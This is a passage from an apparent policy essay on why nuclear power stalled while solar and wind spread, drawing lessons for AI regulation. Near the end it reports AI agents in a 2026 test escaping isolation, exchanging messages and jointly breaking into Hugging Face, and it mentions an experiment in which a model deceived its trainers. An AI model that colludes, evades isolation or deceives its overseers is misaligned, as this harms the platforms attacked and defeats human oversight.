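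The last objection is the most damaging to the paper's conclusion. If costs rose in six of the seven countries, "no inherent trend" depends heavily on South Korea. But the critics also say that each country has its own trend because of its institutions and laws, which is close to what Lovering and colleagues argued. Neither side thinks that building reactors inherently makes costs rise as they did in the United States.

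### Where reactors stayed cheap

According to AEI, another American think tank, the overnight cost of South Korean reactors fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for one begun in 1972 to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, in 2010 dollars. The larger reactors that followed cost between $1,762 and $2,061 per kilowatt. South Korea had skipped the experimental stage by importing large foreign reactors, and one company designs, builds and runs its plants.

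China is a newer and bigger example. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled construction costs from public sources. They found that American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s and French costs at least doubled, while Chinese costs halved by the early 2000s and then stayed about the same. Chinese companies learned to make parts that the country used to import, some at half the price. The state also provided low-interest loans, a stable price for the electricity and steady rules. Chinese reactors usually take five or six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

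China added advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident, and costs still didn't rise much. Stricter safety is therefore affordable at least sometimes, if the builder knows what to build and has practised building it. But few outsiders can check China's figures, and Liu and colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries unreliable. The B1M, a website about construction, gives about $2,000 per kilowatt for China and up to $15,000 for the United States, a gap so large that these problems may not matter much.

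South Korea and China are a problem for anyone who blames ALARA in particular because, as IFP points out, every country has adopted the principle, and the US Navy follows it too. Devanney's theory of the regulator's incentives could explain why the NRC applied ALARA more harshly than others did, but that would put the blame on the regulator's behavior, not the wording of the rule. The dates don't fit ALARA very well either. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, and the United States adopted ALARA only in 1975.

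The Navy also gives some idea of how cheap a well-run programme can be. It has built more than 500 reactor cores, and it reuses its designs and settles them early. It cut the cost of a Virginia-class submarine from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion in constant dollars. Yet nuclear ships have always cost more than ordinary ones, about 50% more according to a 1961 estimate. Fixing everything that went wrong with American power plants would probably make reactors much cheaper, but they might still be expensive.

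The table shows how much of the cost increase each study attributes to safety rules. Nobody has a figure for a whole plant over the whole period.

| Study | What it covers | Assigned to safety rules | Assigned to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 study in IFP | US plants, late 1960s to mid-1970s | A 176% rise in cost | No figure |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | One US design, 1976–1987 | No figure | 72% from indirect costs, which rules and bad management can both raise |
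| Eash-Gates and colleagues | US containment buildings, 1976–2017 | About 30%, from direct interference | About 30% from research and design, about 40% from other problems on site |
| Grubler | France, 1970s to 1990s | Probably little | Larger reactors, French redesigns, slower schedules |
| Lovering and colleagues | Seven countries | No figure | No figure |
| Liu and colleagues | China, with the US and France | No figure | No figure; credits local parts, stable rules and state support |

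### Vogtle and the European projects

Recent Western reactor projects have gone badly under several regulators. Regulation was clearly one cause of the problems at Vogtle. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP1000 design, the NRC required the reactor's outer building to withstand an aircraft strike. People have blamed the change for delays at Vogtle and at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina.

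But much of the trouble had little to do with the NRC's standards. Westinghouse had packed its parts so closely together that workers couldn't install some of them. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections late and with faults. Workers put reinforcing bars in the wrong places, which delayed construction by six months. Crews at Vogtle and VC Summer placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and VC Summer's owners gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

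A licensing reform meant to help may have made things worse. In the 1990s the government replaced the old pair of licences with a single one that covered a complete design before construction started, which should have stopped the rules from changing halfway through. But once regulators had approved every detail, the builders needed several more approvals whenever they had to depart from the plan, which happened often because the design didn't quite fit together.

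Finland and France had similar difficulties with a different reactor, the EPR. Poor concrete delayed the Finnish plant at Olkiluoto by nine months. At Flamanville in France, new requirements arrived while factories were making large components, and companies and inspectors spent years agreeing on what the requirements meant. Britain is building the same type of reactor at Hinkley Point C, and the project's cost estimates have also risen.

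Four countries with separate regulators are unlikely to have written the same bad rules by chance. Their projects did share a new design and builders who were out of practice. The United Arab Emirates had neither problem when it hired an experienced Korean company to build four reactors at Barakah. The project went 25% over budget, and the fourth reactor cost half as much as the first. But earlier regulation may have caused the lack of practice, if it was what stopped construction.

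### The cancelled orders

About 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to Koomey and colleagues. That would be about 50 of the 124 cancellations in EIA's count. The accident can't have caused those, but increasingly strict rules before it might have.

Slowing demand explains some of the cancelled reactor orders. A utility that expects demand to grow by 7% a year has to double its capacity in ten years, but if growth falls to 3%, it needs only about a third more. When growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, utilities had already ordered plants they wouldn't need for a long time. Cancelling one of these plants made sense even if its cost hadn't changed.

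France also overestimated demand, but it kept building. An official commission forecast in 1973 that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, and it used 430. Demand mattered a great deal, but its effect depended on who had to pay for the forecasting error. The French state could accept the surplus, along with a debt at EDF that reached some 230 billion francs by the end of the 1980s. A private American utility with the same surplus might have gone bankrupt.

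High interest rates made slow construction more expensive. In the earlier example, raising the rate from 8% to 12% increases the cost of the ten-year plant from $7,240 to about $8,770, but the cost of the five-year plant only from $5,870 to $6,350. The real burden grew by less than this, because part of a high rate makes up for inflation, which also makes the debt easier to repay. American rates peaked in the early 1980s, so they better explain why utilities abandoned half-built plants than why orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975.

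These causes also made each other worse. A rule that delays construction by two years adds much more to the cost of a reactor when interest rates are high, and a utility with too little demand has less reason to put up with the delay.

### The reforms since May 2025

The American government is now testing the theory that regulation is the obstacle to building reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, to review all its regulations, and to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. A related order set a goal of ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The Department of Energy also started a pilot programme that lets companies build some test reactors without an NRC licence and offers faster licensing for their designs later.

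The radiation rules have also started to change. By July 2026 the NRC had proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the legal dose limits (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). It wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as a worker's possible dose gets closer to the limit (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The Department of Energy had already stopped using ALARA. In late August the NRC was still preparing to abandon the rule (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

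The proposal would remove the main rule that people derive from the linear no-threshold model but keep the dose limits unchanged. Someone who believed there was a safe threshold would presumably want to raise those limits too.

The orders and the ALARA proposal are too recent to have affected reactor costs. In December 2025, *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* (Aris, 2025) reported 26 reactors under construction in China and none in the United States, but this was only seven months after the orders and well before the proposal. Even a reactor that broke ground in early 2027 and took six years to build wouldn't open until 2033.

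The effect may be modest at first. The 18-month limit shortens the part of a project when the owner has spent the least, so it saves little interest unless it also prevents delays during construction. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't expect the end of ALARA to change much at existing large plants, though he thinks clearer rules could help companies designing small reactors move faster. Many of the costs at Vogtle came from quality control, a difficult design and inexperienced builders, which have little to do with ALARA.

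If American companies do start building a lot of reactors, it will also be hard to tell whether the reforms were the reason. AI data centres have increased demand for electricity, and technology companies are willing to pay for new plants. Flat demand helped to stop reactor construction in the 1970s, so rising demand might restart it even if the rules stayed the same. The best evidence that the reforms worked would be a fall in cost per kilowatt between similar plants, especially if the savings came from less rework and fewer inspectors.

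### AI Now's defence of the old rules

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, object to nearly all of this. Khlaaf, who wanted AI companies to meet nuclear standards of evidence, and Sofia Guerra are both engineers. They say the White House called the linear model and ALARA "unscientific" without offering a scientifically supported alternative.

Guerra and Khlaaf accept that the effects of very small doses are uncertain. Below about 100 millisieverts, the evidence of harm is weak or inconclusive, and critics of the linear model say that cells can repair slight DNA damage. But some research suggests that low doses are more dangerous than the model predicts. The main international radiation bodies have considered the alternatives and still recommend the linear model, partly because there is no good human data to support a threshold. Guerra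 and Khlaaf add that ALARA already allows for cost and practicality.

This argument defends the linear model fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of how regulators have used ALARA. The model estimates how much harm a dose does, but not how much money a plant should spend to prevent it. Suppose a shield costs $10 million and the model predicts it will prevent one-twentieth of a death. That is $200 million per life saved, and a hospital could save many more people with the same money. Someone can fully accept the linear model and still think regulators should not require the shield.

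Guerra and Khlaaf's objections to how the government is changing the rules are harder to answer. The 18-month deadline applies to every type of reactor, including designs with no safety record. The NRC now has to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits, and both have reasons to want reactors quickly. When the NRC reviews a design that the Department of Energy has already approved, it will concentrate on new risks instead of starting again. AI companies are also investing in the nuclear companies that would supply their data centres, which might put pressure on those companies to open plants before the plants are ready.

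They also oppose using language models to write licensing documents, which some companies have proposed to save time. Writing a safety case is partly meant to make engineers think through how their plant could fail, and they won't do that if a model writes it. A small, unnoticed mistake could also have serious consequences.

Their report doesn't estimate what the existing rules cost, so it can't show that the rules are worth the money. But they point to a risk that advocates of deregulation tend to leave out. If the government rushed a plant through approval and it had a serious accident, people might stop trusting all nuclear plants, including the safe ones.

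## What public opposition does to a technology's spread

American utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors several years before an accident damaged public trust in nuclear plants, so it is hard to say how much public opposition added to the slowdown. Evidence from other countries, and from wind and solar power, suggests that opponents stop construction when they have leverage, such as a sympathetic political party, a court willing to hear them, or a project so large that delay can ruin its owner.

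### Three Mile Island in the polls

People who expect a warning shot to change AI politics often study the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which frightened the whole country but by most estimates did little physical harm. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at roughly 45%.

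According to a case study of the accident written for people who work on AI policy, much of this was due to film and television. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a company covering up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and journalists kept comparing the accident to the film. In the first week, the accident took up 40% of the evening television news. The plant's owner made things worse by giving reassurances it then had to withdraw. One spokesman said there was no risk at all of a meltdown, but the NRC soon said there was. In a New York Times poll, 36% of people expected a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor can't produce.

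The amount of damage would not have predicted this reaction. Some earlier accidents at American reactors had killed people and got far less attention.

Public support for new nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident, then partly recovered. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls from the ten months after the accident. In a regular Harris poll, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident. Their lead fell to 1 point, recovered to 19 by August, disappeared for a while in the autumn after a presidential commission reported on the accident, and was 12 in January 1980.

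The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points, to 30%. In October 1978, before the accident, 56% already opposed having a plant in their own community, while 35% were in favour.

Poll answers depended heavily on the question, so both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could cite them accurately. Between 67% and 75% approved of a halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% objected to licensing more plants if the government required better safety standards, and only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently.

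A lasting majority against new plants formed only after Chernobyl. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* tracks the longest-running polls and finds support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition from 1986 on. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. Utilities had placed their last order in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, so majority opposition can't have stopped the orders, though it may well have discouraged new ones.

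### Whether the accident stopped construction

The AI case study concludes that nuclear power's slowdown in the 1980s came largely, and perhaps entirely, from economic trends and rules that predated the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, give figures that support this. Utilities usually keep 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, in case a plant breaks down. They had 27% more in 1974, 35% in 1975 and at least 30% from then until 1984. A utility whose customers needed 10 gigawatts at the busiest hour would normally own about 12. With a 35% margin it owned 13.5, and had little reason to finish another reactor. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

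Koomey and Hultman accept that new rules after the accident delayed some plants and raised their costs, and they doubt anyone will ever work out the accident's exact share of the blame. Hultman and Koomey (2013) add in a later article, *Three Mile Island*, that the industry was also in economic trouble worldwide before Fukushima.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, think the Three Mile Island accident did far more damage. They point out that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Abandoning a partly built plant is a bigger decision than cancelling an order, so a count of cancellations understates the change.

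They also use a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the accident. It takes a weighted average of other countries, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the American record up to 1979. The average after that date serves as an estimate of the American record without the accident. The gap between this estimate and the actual record, about 200 reactors, is the accident's estimated effect.

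That is probably much too high. In the late 1970s America still appeared to be building fast because plants ordered years earlier were opening, but its utilities had almost stopped ordering new ones, while France was still placing orders. Comparing America with a mixture of countries that kept building would show a large gap after 1979 even without the accident. The method attributes the whole gap to the accident, including whatever part high interest rates and spare capacity caused. Poberejsky and Gex also calculate that American reactors would be about three times as powerful as they are if the accident hadn't happened. That would be around three gigawatts each, and no country has built a reactor near that size.

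Even so, the accident probably did finish off some plants that utilities would otherwise have completed.

### What Chernobyl changed

Chernobyl is in some ways easier to study, because it frightened people in dozens of countries with different kinds of government. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) followed the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They compared the yearly change in each country's number of working reactors before and after the accident. Since this measures each country against its own past, permanent differences between countries can't explain the result. In some versions they also adjusted for income or for each country's long-run trend.

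After Chernobyl, growth across all 34 countries fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year. It fell by 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and by zero to 0.3 in the other 19. If Chernobyl caused the drop, the effect is very large, because one fewer reactor per year in each of 15 democracies adds up to 150 fewer over a decade.

There are good reasons to doubt that Chernobyl caused all of the slowdown. Every country heard about the accident within days, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and its effect is mixed with those of other changes in the mid-1980s, such as the collapse in oil prices in early 1986. The study also counts working reactors, and a reactor that opened in 1987 had usually been ordered in the 1970s. The United States had 90 of the democracies' 294 reactors in 1985. Its orders had collapsed ten years earlier, so its openings would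 have dwindled in the late 1980s anyway.

An earlier version, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), offers a partial answer. It reports that the drop came from longer construction delays in democracies, which a lack of orders wouldn't obviously cause. Qian also found a bigger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, but the United States has enormous coal reserves and might account for much of that pattern by itself.

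The study's more original findings concern who took advantage of the fear. Members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were no more likely than others to vote against nuclear power before Chernobyl, but became more likely to afterwards, especially when the vote was close. Donations from these companies also rose by about 40%, relative to other firms, in the election cycle of the accident. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident.

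In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some members of Parliament. Makarin and colleagues found that these members made more speeches against nuclear power after Chernobyl, while members sponsored by other unions did not. The mining-sponsored members did not speak more about hospitals or clean water, so a general worry about public health is an unlikely explanation.

These are correlations in a preliminary paper, and a company may give money to politicians who are already changing their minds. The British result is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a frightened public matters more when an organised group already wants the same thing.

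Sweden provides a cleaner test of whether fear changes votes, because rain brought down much more fallout in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to politics. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, found that voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to choose the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. But Sweden still relies heavily on reactors, so the extra votes did not end nuclear power there.

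### Why protesters won in Germany and lost in France

After Chernobyl, children in the German town of Kehl were not allowed to play on the grass, and farmers left their lettuces in the ground. Across the Rhine, around Strasbourg, French authorities declared very similar lettuces harmless. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, use this contrast to show how little the reaction depended on radiation. They counted protests in four countries from newspaper reports. Protest surged in Germany, rose more modestly in Switzerland, barely grew in France and didn't change in the Netherlands.

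German campaigners were already fighting a plant for reprocessing spent fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, when the Chernobyl accident happened. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against the plant. The Social Democrats, one of the country's two biggest parties, had opposed it since 1984, and in the autumn of 1986 they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years.

In France the anti-nuclear movement had shrunk to almost nothing after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party still supported reactors. People in the German city of Saarbrücken demonstrated against the French plant at Cattenom, which nobody in France was challenging. The Dutch government, with an election coming, postponed its decision on two new plants, and only a few dozen people attended the rallies that followed.

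These differences existed before Chernobyl. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies by asking how easily outsiders could influence a decision and how well the government could carry one out.

| Country | Could outsiders influence decisions? | Could the government carry them out? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
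| France | Hardly | Yes | Construction went ahead |
| West Germany | Hardly | With difficulty | Courts and regional governments held plants up |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | A 1980 referendum led to a plan to phase reactors out |
| United States | Yes | With difficulty | Delays, new requirements and an end to orders |

German protesters had little say when the government planned its reactors, but they could obstruct the plans later. According to Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, they made good use of the courts, the federal system and a law about nuclear waste. French protest was just as widespread, but the country's courts, parties and local governments didn't turn it into policy.

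Lawsuits worked mainly by causing delay. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had ever permanently revoked a nuclear plant's licence. But delay alone was expensive, so protesters could do a lot of damage to a project even if they lost in court.

Another explanation is that France had no strong oil companies, so its government needed to protect nuclear power. Kitschelt replies that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power. But West Germany had a lot of coal, which made it easier to retreat.

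*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), a study of costs, points the same way as Kitschelt. It finds that the cost of coal and nuclear plants depends on how far a country spreads political power among local governments. This makes almost no difference to the cost of gas plants, which pollute less and probably bother fewer neighbours.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also found that when movements managed to block or slow nuclear plants, their success won over more of the public and attracted more protesters. An early poll is therefore a poor guide to how a dispute will end, because some of the opinion that matters forms later, in response to who is winning.

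### Opposition to wind and solar

Wind and solar farms also face local opposition. Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2025), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, counted 459 counties and municipalities with severe restrictions on such projects, and 498 projects that opponents had contested. Lawsuits helped to stop Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm proposed in Massachusetts in 2001, which its developer abandoned in 2017 without putting up a turbine. In England, a planning rule in force from 2015 to 2024 meant that a few local objections could block almost any onshore wind farm.

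Projects also wait years for a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, counted about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed American power plants and batteries in the queue at the end of 2024. Of the capacity that had applied between 2000 and 2019, only 13% had opened. This is mainly because many applications are speculative and engineers have to study how each new plant would affect the network. Public opposition contributes too, because people object to new transmission lines and a shortage of lines makes the queue longer.

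President Trump has been the most powerful opponent of American wind farms since January 2025. He stopped new federal approvals for them on his first day back in office. In August 2025 his administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, when it was about 80% complete, and a judge let work resume a month later. In December the administration suspended five offshore projects at once. By early February 2026, judges had let all five resume. Congress had meanwhile cut short the tax credits for wind and solar farms. To qualify, a farm had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or open by the end of 2027.

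Solar kept growing through all this. EIA reported in early 2026 that American developers planned to add about 43 gigawatts of large solar farms that year, which would be a record, along with nearly 12 gigawatts of wind. Developers were rushing some of these projects to qualify for the credits, so the effects of losing the credits will mostly show up later. China installed more than 300 gigawatts of solar in 2025.

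Opposition slowed these technologies without stopping them because blocking one solar farm usually doesn't prevent others from being built. The developer has spent little by the time a county rejects the project, and can try the next county. When objectors in England kept wind turbines off the hills, developers built them at sea, where Britain now has one of the world's largest fleets. In the United States, the renewable projects that suffered most from federal opposition were offshore wind farms, which are the most like nuclear reactors because they cost billions, take years to build and need federal permission.

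An accident at one reactor also damages the reputation of the others, whereas a fire at one solar farm gives people little reason to switch off the rest. After Fukushima, Japan suspended operations at its 54 reactors because people reasonably wondered whether the others had the same weaknesses.

Foreign governments could ignore American objections to both solar and reactors, and China kept building both. This helps explain why solar grew worldwide, but not why it kept growing in the United States despite hundreds of local restrictions. The small size of most projects is a better explanation for that.

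### How much protest has changed before

A survey of protest movements written for the AI debate tries to quantify their influence. It covers technologies chosen for their similarities to AI, such as having powerful companies or governments behind them and opponents who feared a catastrophe. Each estimate is the probability of an outcome with protest minus its probability without protest. For Germany's nuclear phase-out, the estimate is 10 to 30 percentage points. If Germany had a 50% chance of closing its reactors without protest, protest would have raised that to between 60% and 80%.

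| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harvard researchers cancel a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan moves towards a nuclear weapons freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
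| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden drops its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

These are rough guesses. The author, who has joined AI protests, spent only a few hours on each case. The survey also mostly covers technologies that somebody restrained, so it can show that protest sometimes works but not how often it fails.

One reader objected that none of these movements had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The author replied by citing Germany, where a 2010 law extending the lives of reactors was expected to bring their owners around €73 billion in extra profit. The government reversed the law the next year, and the owners sued.

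European campaigners against genetically modified crops had no accident to point to. They took advantage of unrelated scares, including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and talked more about corporate power and injustice than about risk. By 1999 they had won a de facto halt to new approvals in Europe. But American farmers later planted more than 70 million hectares of these crops, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. A regional halt like this wouldn't be enough for people who fear that one dangerous AI system anywhere could harm everyone.

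When the survey appeared in 2023, its author was pessimistic about winning an AI pause, mainly because few powerful politicians supported one. That fits the evidence from France, where a large movement with no major party behind it achieved very little.

### Americans' unease about AI

In October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). On the face of it, this is much stronger opposition than nuclear power faced even in the weeks after Three Mile Island.

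But the two polls asked different things. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" is more like supporting a temporary halt until the safety questions are answered, as at least two-thirds of Americans did in 1979. Most of those people didn't want to close the nuclear plants, and many people who think AI is developing too fast may be happy to keep using it. A fairer comparison would need a poll question that describes a particular ban and its drawbacks.

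The agreement between the parties may matter more than the 64%. German campaigners got much of their strength from a big party that took up their cause. American politicians in either party could find voters who support AI restrictions, although that doesn't yet show whether those voters would choose a candidate because of the issue.

AI's closest equivalent to Three Mile Island came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). A federal system provides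 openings like this because a state can go to court without waiting for Congress.

The AP-NORC poll came three months after the break-in. We can't tell from it whether the break-in changed anyone's mind, because we don't have answers to the same question from just before July.

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to count on events like this. The founder of PauseAI US argues that a disaster warns only people who already know what it would mean. Suppose an AI system controlling hospital equipment killed several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital might blame a power cut, another a bad software update, and a family might suspect murder. By the time investigators traced the deaths to the AI, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people wouldn't believe the finding.

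She also gives a real example from AI safety, where people used to agree that a model caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop everything. When an Anthropic experiment found something like that, experts argued about whether it was what they had predicted, and the chance to act on it passed. She concludes that campaigners should do the slow work of persuading people now, which they would have to do anyway if no disaster came, and she finds it callous to hope for one.

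Three Mile Island supports her view fairly well. Americans had just seen a film that explained what a meltdown was and who would lie about it, and campaigners had been organising for years. Earlier accidents, without that preparation, went almost unnoticed. Someone who replied to her preferred the term "windows of opportunity" and suggested keeping finished policy proposals ready for when one opens. She thought this was compatible with her own advice. The case study of Three Mile Island also recommends having proposals ready, because the reforms to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after the accident did little to make reactors safer.

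There was less confusion about the Hugging Face break-in than in her hospital example, because investigators established fairly quickly that AI agents were responsible. But most people find a break-in at a software platform harder to picture than a reactor meltdown, and it didn't force anyone to leave home.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Opponents have had more success against the data centres that AI runs on. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of American data centres that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That August, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre. Its developer went ahead with a revised plan outside the city.

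Tucson's experience is closer to a county's fight against a solar farm than to Germany's nuclear phase-out. If a town refuses a site, the company can look for another one or build abroad. If enough towns refuse, companies will have to pay more and wait longer, but they can use their existing data centres in the meantime.

People who live near data centres also have different concerns from people who fear advanced AI. They mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise. American anti-nuclear campaigners gained a lot by joining larger movements against pollution and nuclear weapons, and people who want to slow AI could similarly ally with opponents of data centres. The alliance might not last, because a company could satisfy many of the neighbours by building its own power station and using less water, and still train the same model.

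## Why solar and wind spread faster than reactors

China is a good place to compare reactors with solar panels because its government wants both, its reactors are cheap by world standards, and protesters have little power to stop either. Even so, Chinese solar output grew by 336 terawatt-hours in 2025 and nuclear output by only 37, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual survey for the energy think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026).

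Western rules and protesters can't explain a ninefold gap in China, which supports the view that cost and design largely decide how fast a technology spreads. Caution may account for part of the gap, since the Chinese government shelved its plans for inland reactors after the Fukushima accident. Solar panels are small factory products, and companies tend to get better at making such things much faster than at building power stations. But governments paid for a lot of the early production, so solar is a poor example of a technology that succeeded because the state left it alone.

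### What the world built in 2025

| | Solar | Wind | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 (gigawatts) | 511 | 159 | 3 |
| Total capacity, end of 2025 (gigawatts) | about 2,400 | about 1,300 | 400 |
| Electricity generated in 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 2,778 | 2,715 | 2,812 |
| Increase on 2024 (terawatt-hours) | 636 | 205 | 35 |
| Levelized cost of new plants (dollars per megawatt-hour) | 44 | 33 (onshore) | No worldwide figure |

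The costs and the new solar and wind capacity are from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The solar and wind totals are from IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026), and the nuclear total is from the World Nuclear Association. The new nuclear capacity, one reactor each in China, India and Russia, is an IAEA figure reported in Renewable Energy Industry's *Global nuclear power plant market stagnates in 2025* (2026). The electricity figures are from Ember.

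Other counts differ somewhat. Ember's figure for new solar is higher, at 647 gigawatts, mostly because it counts the direct current that panels can produce, which is usually more than a solar farm delivers to the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, puts nuclear output at 2,850 terawatt-hours, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). World Nuclear Association's figure is lower, at 2,702 terawatt-hours, probably because it leaves out electricity the plants use themselves.

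Comparing capacity alone makes nuclear power look worse than it is. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* reports that the world added 180 times as much solar and wind capacity as nuclear capacity in 2025. But a gigawatt of nuclear power with a capacity factor of 90% produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, while a gigawatt of solar at 15% produces about 1.3. At those rates, it takes six gigawatts of solar to match one of nuclear, though in the United States it takes nearly four. The worldwide totals fit the six-to-one ratio almost exactly, with six times as much solar capacity as nuclear and nearly the same amount of electricity from each.

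Even at those capacity factors, the panels added in 2025 will produce about 670 terawatt-hours a year, 29 times the new reactors' output of about 23. Seven old reactors also closed that year. From 2005 to 2024 the world started up 104 reactors and closed 101, and 51 of the new ones were in China, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025).

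In April 2026, Ember expected solar and wind to each overtake nuclear power in electricity generation that year. The IEA expects nuclear output to reach 3,279 terawatt-hours by 2030, an increase of about 430 terawatt-hours in five years. Solar output grew by about 1.5 times that amount in 2025 alone.

The EIA estimates that power from American reactors opening in 2031 will cost about $88 per megawatt-hour, twice the world average for solar. This is the closest official figure available for comparison, since IRENA doesn't estimate the cost of nuclear power. The solar average is low partly because so much solar is in China. Outside China, new solar averages $55 and onshore wind $51.

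Solar costs $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany, compared with $36 in China. Dardour and colleagues attribute the difference to slow permits, delays in connecting to the grid, and higher costs for everything except the panels. Permitting therefore raises the cost of solar as well as reactors, but solar has become cheap enough to spread anyway.

### Learning curves

A learning curve relates the cost of a product to the total amount that people have ever made. The usual formula is:

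cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the cost at the starting point, Q₀ is total production up to then, Q is total production now, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. When total production doubles, Q/Q₀ equals 2, so the cost falls to 2^(−b) times its earlier value. The **learning rate** is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b).

With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024 and the cost by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so something that cost $100 would then cost about $11.

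The learning rate can also be negative. If the cost rose by 10% with each doubling, the same $100 product would cost $259 after ten doublings. American and French reactors had negative learning rates for decades, partly because of new rules, larger designs and bad management. More recently, the levelized cost of nuclear power rose by 22% over about ten years while that of solar farms fell by 88%, according to PV Tech's *Slow, expensive nuclear no climate champion as PV costs drop* (2019).

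Because the formula depends on the number of doublings, a product made in small units has a big advantage. The world's solar capacity equals about six billion 400-watt panels, which is more than 32 doublings from the first panel. The world has built between 600 and 700 reactors, or about nine doublings. Companies started building eleven reactors in 2025, and at that rate doubling the number ever built would take more than fifty years. Solar output has been doubling about every three years.

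Dardour and colleagues estimate learning rates since 2010 of about 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind, based on the full cost of installing a plant. Their solar estimates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. The European rate probably overstates how much European builders learned, because the panels they bought were getting cheaper mainly due to production in China. The estimate attributes the whole fall in cost to Europe's own, much smaller number of doublings in installed capacity.

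Making more panels can lower their cost, but a learning curve also doesn't show how much of the fall this caused, because lower costs increase sales. Prices sometimes fall for reasons that have little to do with experience. The price of panels fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built a huge number of factories and were selling at close to cost. IRENA expects the cost of installing solar to fall by only about 40% over the next ten years, after an 88% fall since 2010.

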